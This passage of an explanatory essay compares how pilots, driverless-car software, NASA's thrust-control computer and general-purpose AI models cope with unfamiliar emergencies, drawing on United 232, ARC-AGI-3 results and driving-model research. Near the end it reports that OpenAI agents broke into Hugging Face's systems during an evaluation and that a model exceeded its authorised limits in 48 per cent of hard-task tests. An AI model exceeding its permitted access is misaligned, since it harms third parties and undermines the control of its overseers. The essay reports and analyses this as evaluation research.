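Human learning is slower and less even. A motorist who is frightened after blundering into a coned-off lane will probably be more careful for years, but only that person learns the lesson, and other motorists go on making the same mistake. One advantage over the June update is that the motorist's caution is likely to extend to flares, barrels and police cars, because the fright was about the people working there. To get the same breadth from a software repair, an engineer has to build it in and then test for it.

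The DMV could therefore learn most by testing the software on closures that Waymo's engineers did not use when designing the repair. These could have unfamiliar markings, gaps in the cones, police instead of road crews, and another hazard in the open lane. Doing well on replays of the May and November incidents would mostly show that the software no longer fails in those places. Independent testers could choose the scenes in advance and run them in simulation and on a closed track, where a wrong turn would not endanger anyone.

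## United 232: a crew improvises, and a machine later learns the same task

Waymo's engineers could simulate closed lanes once they had recordings of them. The crew of United Airlines flight 232 had no such help on 19 July 1989, when their DC-10 lost all the hydraulic power that moved its control surfaces. The manufacturer, the airline and the regulator had thought this too unlikely to need a procedure, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990). The crew steered with the engines for 44 minutes and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived. Six years later, NASA landed a similar airliner using a computer that steered by engine thrust.

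### What failed, and what the captain tried

The aircraft was flying from Denver to Chicago at 37,000 feet when a disk in its tail engine broke apart because of a crack that inspectors had missed. The DC-10 had three separate hydraulic systems, and one was enough to fly and land. But all three had parts in the tail. Engine fragments cut the lines of two systems, and the break-up tore away parts of the third. This was a common-cause failure, in which one event disabled all three systems, and the DC-10 had no manual backup.

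The first officer, William Records, was flying and found that he could not control the aircraft as it began a descending turn to the right. The captain, Alfred Haynes, took over and got no response either. He then reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings began to level.

This worked because the two remaining engines were on opposite wings. If the right engine pushes harder than the left, the nose swings left. The wings are swept back, so the right wing then meets the air more squarely and produces more lift than the left, and the aircraft rolls and starts to turn left. Haynes had reduced thrust on the left, which has the same effect as adding it on the right.

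The response is slow. In tests on an MD-11, a later relative of the DC-10, Burcham, Burken and colleagues found that a thrust difference of about 20,000 pounds rolled the aircraft at an average of 1.5 degrees a second (*Development and Flight Test of an Emergency Flight Control System*, 1997). At that rate, a 15-degree bank would take about ten seconds.

### Four pilots and a controller

The flight engineer, Dudley Dvorak, had only 33 hours of experience on the DC-10. He saw that the gauges for hydraulic pressure and fluid showed zero, so the crew knew what they had lost, whereas the pilots of Air France 447 never worked out what was wrong. Dvorak contacted the airline's maintenance centre, but the staff there had nothing to add to the instructions the crew already had. He also dumped fuel and later went into the cabin to look at the damaged tail.

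Dennis Fitch, an off-duty United instructor on the DC-10, was travelling in first class and offered to help. Haynes sent him to inspect the wings, then gave him the throttles so that Haynes and Records could keep trying the ordinary controls. The aircraft kept pulling to the right, so Fitch had to set each engine differently and worked one throttle with each hand. Burcham and colleagues report that the right engine had to produce about twice as much thrust as the left to keep the wings level.

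Fitch had reportedly looked into how to fly a DC-10 without hydraulics after an earlier accident in Japan, so the crew may not have started from nothing. But Haynes had levelled the wings with thrust well before Fitch reached the cockpit. He understood how engine thrust affects an aircraft and could use that knowledge for a purpose no checklist mentioned.

First Officer Records suggested speeds and a shallow descent, while Haynes made the decisions and spoke to the cabin crew and the controller. The controller gave them headings towards the airport and warned them of a tall tower. The controller had planned for them to use a runway almost 9,000 feet long, but the aircraft lined up with a shorter, closed one. Left turns were difficult, so Haynes continued towards the closed runway, and the emergency crews moved their vehicles off it.

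In the last 20 seconds the aircraft flew at an average of 215 knots and descended at 1,620 feet a minute. About 100 feet above the ground, the nose and right wing dropped. Haynes told Fitch to close the throttles, and Fitch replied that they would lose control if he did. The right wingtip struck the start of the runway, and the aircraft broke up, turned over and burned. The crash killed 112 people, including a passenger who died 31 days later and is officially counted as seriously injured.

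Preparation mattered on the ground too. The airport had held a mass-casualty exercise in 1987 and another drill a month before the crash. Emergency workers told investigators that this training had been a great help.

### Why the aircraft kept rising and falling

The crew had rough control over turns, but they could not stop a slow pitching motion called the phugoid. The jammed tail surfaces fixed the speed at which lift balanced weight. When the aircraft flew slower than this, it sank and gained speed. It then overshot that speed, produced too much lift and climbed until it was slow again. Pilots with working controls suppress the motion so easily that they don't notice it.

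A standard approximation, which ignores drag, gives the time for one full swing at speed *v*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity:

time for one swing = √2 × π × *v* / *g*

At 215 knots, or about 111 metres a second, the result is 50 seconds. The NTSB puts the actual figure at about a minute. In the same idealised motion, if the speed swings ten knots either side of the balanced speed, the aircraft rises and falls about 190 feet from its average path. It climbs and descends at up to about 1,400 feet a minute, so an aircraft that reaches the runway at the wrong point in the swing will hit it hard.

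Thrust can damp the swing, but only if it is timed correctly. Jet engines respond slowly at low power, and the aircraft responds more slowly still. The NTSB estimates that a manoeuvre using thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to take full effect. If a correction takes effect 25 seconds late in a 50-second swing, the aircraft is already moving the other way, and the correction makes the swing larger. Fitch also had to keep the two engines at different settings throughout, or the aircraft would roll.

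The manufacturer, Douglas, later wrote to all DC-10 operators, advising pilots to add power just as the nose starts to fall and cut it as soon as the nose starts to rise. It also advised them to switch off the autopilot and the automatic thrust control. The automatic thrust control adjusts thrust to hold a chosen speed, so it would interfere with a crew using thrust to steer.

### What simulator trials found

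After the crash, the NTSB had airline captains, instructors and test pilots fly a DC-10 simulator with the same failure. They could control speed, direction, touchdown point or rate of descent separately, but controlling them all at once was virtually impossible. Landing at a chosen point and speed was largely a matter of chance. The investigators concluded that crews could not be trained for such a landing, and that nobody could have landed the damaged aircraft safely on a runway.

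That conclusion is about landing, but pilots can learn to steer with thrust. In later MD-11 simulator sessions, Burcham and colleagues found that the task was very hard at first, but that pilots improved quickly and could hold a rough course with constant effort. Such practice might give a crew more time or help them reach an airport, even if the landing remained risky.

For a decade, United had also given its crews more general training in sharing information and using everyone's help, and the NTSB thought the pilots' teamwork showed the value of this training. One crew without a comparison group is weak evidence for that. Still, Haynes immediately accepted a stranger's help, which is the sort of behaviour the training encourages and would be useful in many emergencies that airlines haven't anticipated.

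### Crews who were less fortunate

United 232 is famous partly because so many people survived, which makes it a poor guide to how crews usually fare. Two other airliners lost all their hydraulics, and both crews tried to steer using engine thrust.

| Flight | Aircraft and damage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Japan Airlines 123, August 1985 | Boeing 747 that also lost most of its tail fin | Hit a mountain, killing 520 of 524 people |
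| United 232, July 1989 | DC-10 that also lost its tail engine | Crashed on the runway, killing 112 of 296 people |
| DHL freighter, November 2003 | Airbus A300 with its left wing on fire after a missile hit it near Baghdad | Landed and ran off the runway, with all three crew alive |

The Japanese crew used the throttles for more than 30 minutes but never gained effective control. They may have been just as resourceful as the other crews, but their 747 was harder to fly because it had lost most of its fin and kept swinging from side to side as well as rising and falling. The DHL crew did what the simulator trials had suggested was close to impossible, though in a different aircraft with different damage. Three flights are too few to separate the effect of the crews' skill from that of their aircraft's condition.

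Some crews also have no time to experiment. In 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost a cargo door near Paris, which damaged the control cables to its tail. The plane dived into the ground, killing all 346 people on board. Burcham and colleagues think more thrust from the wing engines might have pulled it out of the dive, but the crew had less than 90 seconds to think of it. Haynes and his colleagues had 44 minutes, in daylight with good visibility.

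In 1977, the captain of a Delta Air Lines TriStar worked out how to control his aircraft much faster. Part of the tail had jammed and was forcing the nose up, and the aircraft was about to stall in cloud. He cut the wing engines and set the tail engine to full power. Because the tail engine sits high on the aircraft, this pushed the nose down. The crew then moved passengers forward and landed safely. Burcham and colleagues doubt that a less capable crew could have done it.

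An improvised technique can also become a written procedure for later crews. In 1974, a US Air Force B-52 bomber lost hydraulic control of its tail near Dayton, Ohio. The crew used the throttles and airbrakes to control pitch, but the aircraft hit the ground on a downward swing. All eight men survived. The Air Force then made test flights and wrote a procedure, which called for a faster landing with the flaps up. When another B-52 had a similar failure in 1981, its crew followed the procedure. They landed hard enough to crack the fuselage, but nobody was hurt and the Air Force repaired the aircraft.

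### A computer takes over the throttles

Warwick, in the aviation magazine *Flight International*, described NASA's work on thrust control as a response to accidents of this kind. Vintage Aviation News' *Flight Test Files* traces the idea to a sketch that NASA engineer Bill Burcham drew on a napkin during a flight to St Louis. His team first tested a thrust-control system in flight on an F-15 fighter, then adapted it to the MD-11 by changing only the software in existing computers.

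The pilot turns the ordinary autopilot knobs to choose a direction and an angle of climb or descent. The computer compares these with what the aircraft is doing and adjusts the thrust of the two wing engines. In simplified form, the rule for climbing and descending is:

change in thrust on both engines = *A* × (chosen angle − actual angle) − *B* × rate at which the nose is rising

The engineers tune the numbers *A* and *B*. The first term adds thrust when the aircraft is flying below the chosen angle. The second cuts thrust while the nose is rising and adds it while the nose is falling, the timing Douglas had recommended to pilots. A similar rule changes the difference in thrust between the engines to turn the aircraft and stop it swinging from side to side.

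McDonnell Douglas, the MD-11's manufacturer, estimated in a study that the computer could raise the damping ratio of the phugoid from 0.02 to 0.55. Each swing would then be less than 2 per cent as large as the one before, instead of about 88 per cent.

Engineers wrote the controller's rules and corrected them after tests, whereas Gigaflow's driving network learned by trial and error. One early version worked in a simplified simulation but did badly in a more realistic one, mainly because real engines respond unevenly. Later, in flight, the MD-11 turned too slowly for pilots to line up easily with a runway in rough air. The engineers adjusted the rules, which cut the time for a five-degree change of direction from 22 seconds to 17.

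### The landings of 1995

On 29 August 1995, the test pilot Gordon Fullerton landed the MD-11 twice at Edwards Air Force Base in California. NASA calls the earlier landing the first by a transport aircraft under engine power only, but the later one fits that description better. In the earlier landing, the aircraft was sinking at 8 feet a second and accelerating downward at 30 feet up, so a safety pilot briefly raised the nose with the normal controls. The aircraft touched down 25 feet left of the centreline.

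For the second landing, Fullerton reduced the angle of descent in two steps near the ground. Rising warm air tipped the aircraft into an eight-degree bank at 100 feet, and the computer levelled it without any action from him. The aircraft landed on the centreline, and the safety pilot did not intervene.

| | United 232 | MD-11, second landing |
|---|---|---|
| Approach speed | 215 knots | 175 knots |
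| Rate of descent | 27 feet a second, averaged over the last 20 seconds | 4 feet a second at touchdown |
| Flaps | Retracted | Extended |
| Aircraft | Badly damaged and pulling to the right | Undamaged |
| Backup | None | Safety pilot with working controls |

The MD-11 is built to touch down at descent rates of up to 10 feet a second at its maximum landing weight. The difference between the two landings is very large, but much of it may come from Fullerton's easier conditions. His aircraft was intact, and its crew had set it up for a low speed before they let go of the controls.

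Pilots also flew tests in harder conditions, including approaches with the flaps retracted and one with the rudders offset to imitate the pull on United 232. That approach stayed well lined up until the pilot broke it off at 200 feet, as planned. In November, the crew switched off all the hydraulics at altitude and flew for 25 minutes. They also linked the controller to the airport's landing beams, and the aircraft landed with nobody touching the controls, descending at about one foot a second at touchdown.

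A fairer way to judge the computer's contribution is to compare it with flights of the same type of aircraft without it. In 1992, pilots flew an undamaged MD-11 for almost four hours by moving the throttles themselves. Of their four low approaches, only one might have led to a safe landing on the runway. With the computer, pilots new to the system could fly a successful approach on their first attempt in smooth air. In rough air they needed three or four attempts before they lined up consistently, and an emergency may allow only one. Burcham and colleagues did not run the two sets of flights as a controlled comparison, but the difficulty pilots had with manual throttle control matches the findings of the DC-10 simulator trials.

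### A solution without a customer

NASA's system has not gone into airline service. One likely reason is that regulators had already dealt with the failure that caused the Sioux City crash. They required DC-10 operators to fit a valve that traps some hydraulic fluid if the lines in the tail are cut, preserving limited control of pitch and roll. The MD-11 had this valve from the start. The valve is simpler than steering by thrust, but it protects against only one kind of damage. Eight years after Fullerton's landings, the DHL crew over Baghdad still had to work the throttles by hand.

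Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, sells a system called Autoland that lands small aircraft in a different emergency. It is designed mainly for when a pilot collapses. The system chooses an airport, broadcasts its planned actions by radio, lands the aircraft and stops it. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and Autoland switched on automatically and landed the aircraft at an airport near Denver. Garmin said this was the first time the system had been used from start to finish in a real emergency.

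Autoland announced by radio that the pilot was incapacitated. According to the aircraft's operator, both pilots were conscious, had put on oxygen masks and chose to leave the system on. The announcement was wrong, but landing promptly was sensible whether or not the pilots were incapacitated. Autoland could not have saved United 232, because it flies with the normal control surfaces.

NASA's controller damps an aircraft's pitching more steadily than a pilot with a throttle in each hand, and Autoland can land a plane when no pilot is able to fly. Engineers decided beforehand which emergency each system would handle and which controls it would use. Haynes had to discover in flight that his engines were the only controls he had left, which NASA's controller had no means of doing. A general-purpose model trained on text about aircraft might at least generate the idea of steering with the engines.

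## General-purpose AI models in unfamiliar settings

A general-purpose model might suggest steering an airliner with its engines because its training text included accounts of United 232. It might also work the idea out from how thrust moves an aircraft, as Haynes did. Either way, the action must come in time to save anyone. By late 2026, machines had progressed much further in some of these abilities than in others, but people who say that AI lacks world understanding often treat knowledge, reasoning in new situations and timely action as one ability.

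### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests for AI, released 135 small games to measure reasoning in new situations, and its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains their design. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels combine the rules from earlier ones. Only 25 of the games are public, so developers cannot train their models on the rest.

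The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas, for example that objects persist and collide, that things fall, and that some objects pursue goals. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a model knows what traffic cones are for.

The ARC Prize Foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games for its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark at a centre in San Francisco. About ten people attempted each game, once each, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve all the games is therefore true of the group but not of a typical player. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. People succeeded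 in 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42 per cent, and the private games are harder. Impatience probably explains some of the failures, since half of all unsuccessful attempts in the wider study lasted less than six minutes.

### How the score works

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people who completed the same level. The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions those people needed.

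level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it scores 25 per cent for the level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. Suppose a model matches the baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and then gets stuck:

game score = (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15 per cent

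A model that finished every level would score only 25 per cent if it always took twice as many actions as the baseline, so a score of 62.7 per cent does not mean that a model solved 62.7 per cent of the games.

### From 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months

| Model | Developer | Official score on private games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Anthropic | 0.50 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1.5 per cent |
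| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7.8 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Anthropic | 30.2 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI | 62.7 per cent |

The best score at launch was 0.37 per cent, for a Google model, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation then relaxed the human baseline, which had been the second-best player, and Opus 4.6 had the highest score, at 0.50 per cent. That change raised scores by about half a percentage point, so it explains almost none of the later rise. The score for Opus 4.8 comes from Alberto's summer commentary, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. He also writes that people reliably score above 90 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with a 42 per cent completion rate.

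ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines why models were failing in the spring, using 160 replays and the reasoning that the models wrote as they played. Most often, a model noticed what an action did but never turned this into a rule for winning. In one game, Opus 4.7 recorded by its fourth step that a key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another key dipped it in paint. It never combined the two actions by turning the container the right way and then dipping it.

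The models' extensive knowledge of games also hindered them, because they mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a key-matching game as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at bricks, and wasted moves on that theory.

Opus 5 and Astra handled the games differently. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated some tasks into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra kept notes in its own compact code, recording where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next.

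These gains may not reflect general reasoning alone. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games was public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. The researcher Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his own private set of puzzle games, and found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8. Opus 5 did well on a puzzle with common rules, but scored below the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on one genre of puzzle, though his test cannot show what Anthropic did. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came later.

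### Why the same model also scored 99.9 per cent

To play a game, a model needs a harness, the software that shows it each new grid and passes its chosen action back to the game. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of dropping them. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

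*OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol had used the Standard harness. The like-for-like rise is from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued that the Standard harness held the company's models back. OpenAI ran Sol with settings much like those of the Provider Adapter, and Sol scored 38.3 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with the official 7.8 per cent. That would be nearly a fivefold rise, but OpenAI claims a tripling, so the two figures may not cover the same games. François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, accepts such settings if every customer can use them and nobody built them for this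 test.

The higher figure is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who could remember their thinking from one move to the next. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected machines to need much more exploration than people, even in games the machines could solve. That is still true of programs that try moves more or less blindly, but not of Astra.

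Memory seems to have mattered more than how long the model reasoned about each move. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent through the Provider Adapter. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The foundation paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

Scores are much lower on limited hardware. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) reports a score of 16.53 in the foundation's public competition, where an entry has nine hours on one graphics processor without a network connection. The competition uses different private games and much smaller systems, so the gap between 16.53 and 62.7 does not measure the effect of hardware alone. Still, a driverless car that loses its connection is similarly limited to its onboard computer.

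### What the games leave out

Astra can start with controls it doesn't know, try one, see what changes and work out a rule it can use later. Haynes did something similar when he reduced thrust on one engine and watched the wings begin to level. Some machines can now reason about situations they have never practised, at least in small worlds with fixed rules. In March 2026, when the best score was below 1 per cent, it was still reasonable to claim that none could.

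Unlike in an emergency in the air or on the road, nothing in these games moves until the player acts. The designers chose this format to test reasoning rather than reflexes. The score counts actions but not thinking time, so a model could take ten minutes over each move without losing points. By contrast, the crew of Air France 447 had less than four and a half minutes between the autopilot's disconnection and the crash into the sea.

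Many games also let the player undo a move, and people in the tests could restart a level. A player can press a button and learn from what goes wrong, but a pilot may not survive that kind of experiment. Haynes's first trial with the throttles was safe partly because he was flying at 37,000 feet.

Perception is also easier in the games, because each cell of the grid has one of 16 exact colours, whereas a self-driving car has to detect a worker's outline in rain or glare. ARC Prize calls the games tightly bounded, with predictable rules and fixed goals, and says they do not represent the complexity of the real world.

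### Driving models that put reasons into words

Some developers hope to apply this kind of reasoning to driving with vision-language-action models, which take in camera images, produce text and choose movements. Unlike a narrow controller, such a model could in principle use what it learned from text about police officers, school buses and roadworks.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes one such system. Camera images and data on the car's recent motion go into a model that NVIDIA had already trained to answer questions about physical scenes. The model writes a short explanation that links a driving decision to its cause, such as slowing down because a cyclist is moving into the lane. A separate component then uses the model's internal results to generate the car's path for the next few seconds.

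NVIDIA's researchers first trained the system to imitate recorded driving, then to write explanations like those in a specially prepared set of examples. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward sound explanations, good paths, and paths that matched the explanation.

On difficult scenes, NVIDIA's system planned up to 12 per cent more accurately than a version that produced only a path, without explanations. This test was open-loop, meaning that the researchers compared planned paths with recorded ones and the plan could not affect what happened next. In a closed-loop test, the car's movements change the scene, so small errors can compound. The system had fewer close encounters with other road users than the path-only version in closed-loop simulation, and NVIDIA also drove it on city streets. These are the developer's own results, and they do not establish how the system would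 compare with an attentive human driver.

The computing delay was 99 milliseconds. In that time, before the brakes begin to act, a car travels about 0.75 metres at 17 mph and 3.1 metres at 70 mph. This is fast enough to be useful, but the system achieves it by keeping its explanations short. If a model writes 100 words a second, a ten-word reason takes a tenth of a second, while 200 words of careful analysis take two seconds, in which a car at 70 mph covers 63 metres.

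Engineers can avoid some of this delay by running slow and fast processes in parallel. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that updates its map about twice a second, its planned path ten times a second and its flight controls 200 times a second. Each part uses the latest output of the others without waiting for a new one. A car could likewise keep its distance from the vehicle ahead while a slower model works out why police cars are spread across the freeway.

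The arrangement is safe only if the car behaves sensibly while the slower part is still working. Some of Waymo's cars failed to do this during the San Francisco blackout and blocked streets while waiting for remote assistance.

### Data on rare scenes

Models of this kind need examples of unusual situations with explanations attached. *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* (Kannan, 2026) describes a collection of such examples published by Motional, a developer of driverless cars. The collection contains 20,000 clips from human driving, with scenes such as lane closures, emergency vehicles, stalled cars, animals and people emerging from behind obstacles. Motional used AI models and human checkers to add 247,000 annotations. Some describe where things are, others give a suitable decision and the reason for it, and others describe what might have happened if the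 driver had acted differently.

Kannan, a vice-president at Motional, argues that a driving model must be able to reason through situations it has never encountered, and that the right data are key to this. His article presents the data but no results from any model trained on them. Motional planned to start a public contest in September 2026 and choose the winners in December, which should produce some results from outside the company.

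The clips may be less rare than the description suggests. Motional selected them from 10,000 hours of driving, so on average they come up twice an hour. If those hours were ordinary driving, a regular driver meets most of these scenes often. A model can still learn a good deal from them, but success on them would be weak evidence of how it would handle events that happen once in a career.

Tests on less familiar scenes are less encouraging. SimLingo is also a driving model that uses language, and its success rate fell by roughly 30 per cent on Fail2Drive's rare and difficult routes. Fail2Drive is a closed-loop test, so it is closer to real driving than a comparison with recorded paths. Putting a driving decision into words evidently does not remove the effects of distribution shift.

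### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A written explanation is useful to engineers only if it reflects what made the car act. NVIDIA's researchers checked part of this by comparing the action named in the explanation with the path the system chose. If the explanation was to slow down, the car had to slow down along the chosen path. Reinforcement learning raised this agreement by 37 per cent, so the explanations and the driving had disagreed noticeably before.

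A car's explanation must match its movement to be correct, but a match does not prove much. The car might slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking, while the text it generates gives a cyclist as the reason. An engineer could test the explanation by removing the cyclist from a simulated scene and leaving everything else unchanged. If the car still slows down by the same amount, the cyclist was not the cause.

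In the ARC-AGI-3 replays, Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while stating in its written reasoning that a click teleported the character it controlled. This theory was false, but the level was forgiving enough that the mistake didn't matter. On the next level, where the player had to push objects and match shapes, the model kept acting on the false theory and never recovered.

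A self-driving car could likewise avoid coned-off lanes for the wrong reason, and its good record would keep people from noticing the error until a road crew used different markers.

### Human-like weaknesses

General-purpose models learn largely from human writing, so they might also pick up human ways of failing. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes a possible example. An independent developer had set up Gemini 2.5 Pro to play a Pokémon game, in which the player's team of creatures loses health in fights. When the team's health was low, the model's written reasoning kept returning to the need to heal the team or escape. Google's researchers wrote that the model simulated "panic" and noticed that its reasoning got worse at the same time. For stretches of the game, the model stopped using a tool that would have found a route for it.

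This behavior resembles the narrowed attention of a pilot under stress, but it is not evidence that the model felt anything. It was not a startle response either, and the model was not short of time, because the game waited for each move.

There are simpler explanations. Human stories contain many characters who panic when they are close to defeat, and a model trained on them may continue a desperate situation in the same style. The model also reads its own earlier text, so one urgent sentence makes another more likely. Google's researchers saw a related problem in long games, where the model tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans. The observation comes from ordinary play, not a designed experiment, and a weak team also makes the game harder. To separate these causes, researchers could give the model the same position and history, but with the alarmed sentences removed,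 and see whether it goes back to using the tool.

Whatever the cause, the effect could matter in an emergency. A model advising a pilot would receive alarming messages just when it most needed to reason well. A model trained on human language may not perform equally well in calm and alarming circumstances, even though computers don't startle.

Difficult tasks can also change a model's behaviour for reasons that have little to do with fear. In 2026 OpenAI tested whether its models would exceed their authorised limits when a task was very hard or impossible. It built the test after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, exceeded its limits 48 per cent of the time in this test, while Astra never did.

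The model may have learned this behavior from human writing, since an employee with an impossible target may also be tempted to break the rules. But developers reward models for completing tasks, and that alone could teach a model to look for a way around a limit. OpenAI's test cannot separate these explanations because it did not vary the pressure while keeping the task the same. OpenAI was also testing its own product, and its announcement does not give the number of cases.

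The best-documented weakness that models share with people is sticking with a wrong interpretation of a situation. Opus 4.7 kept clicking on targets after its theory had stopped working, much as the crew of Air France 447 never recognised the stall. GPT-5.5 had the opposite problem in the spring tests. In one game, it wrote down the correct idea, that the pieces moved as mirror images, but then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi without settling on a plan.

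### Knowledge, reasoning and action in time

Lack of general knowledge is now a weak explanation for a general-purpose model's failure in an unfamiliar setting. Even the models that scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 could draw on knowledge of a dozen other games, but they had difficulty telling when it applied. The evidence of improvement is strongest for reasoning in new settings. ARC Prize is independent of the developers, its private games were new to the people who tried them, and the rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent is too large for changes in scoring to explain. Ning's results with Opus 5 suggest that it is less certain how far the improvement carries over to games of a different design, let alone to roads.

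Progress towards acting reliably in time is much harder to establish. The 99-millisecond delay shows that a driving model can produce a brief reason fast enough to be useful, but Astra's reasoning took far more effort, in an environment that did not change while it reasoned. No result described here shows reasoning of that quality in a moving vehicle with a deadline.

Showing that a model is reliable would also take far more test cases than 55 games. If a model drove through 3,000 different unfamiliar road closures without a serious mistake, an engineer could be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate on closures of that kind was below one in 1,000. The model would have to do this in real time, on the car's own computer, with closures that its developers had not seen. Waymo's cars were still entering closed freeway lanes in November 2026, so a test of this kind would be more useful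 to road workers than another perfect score on a game.
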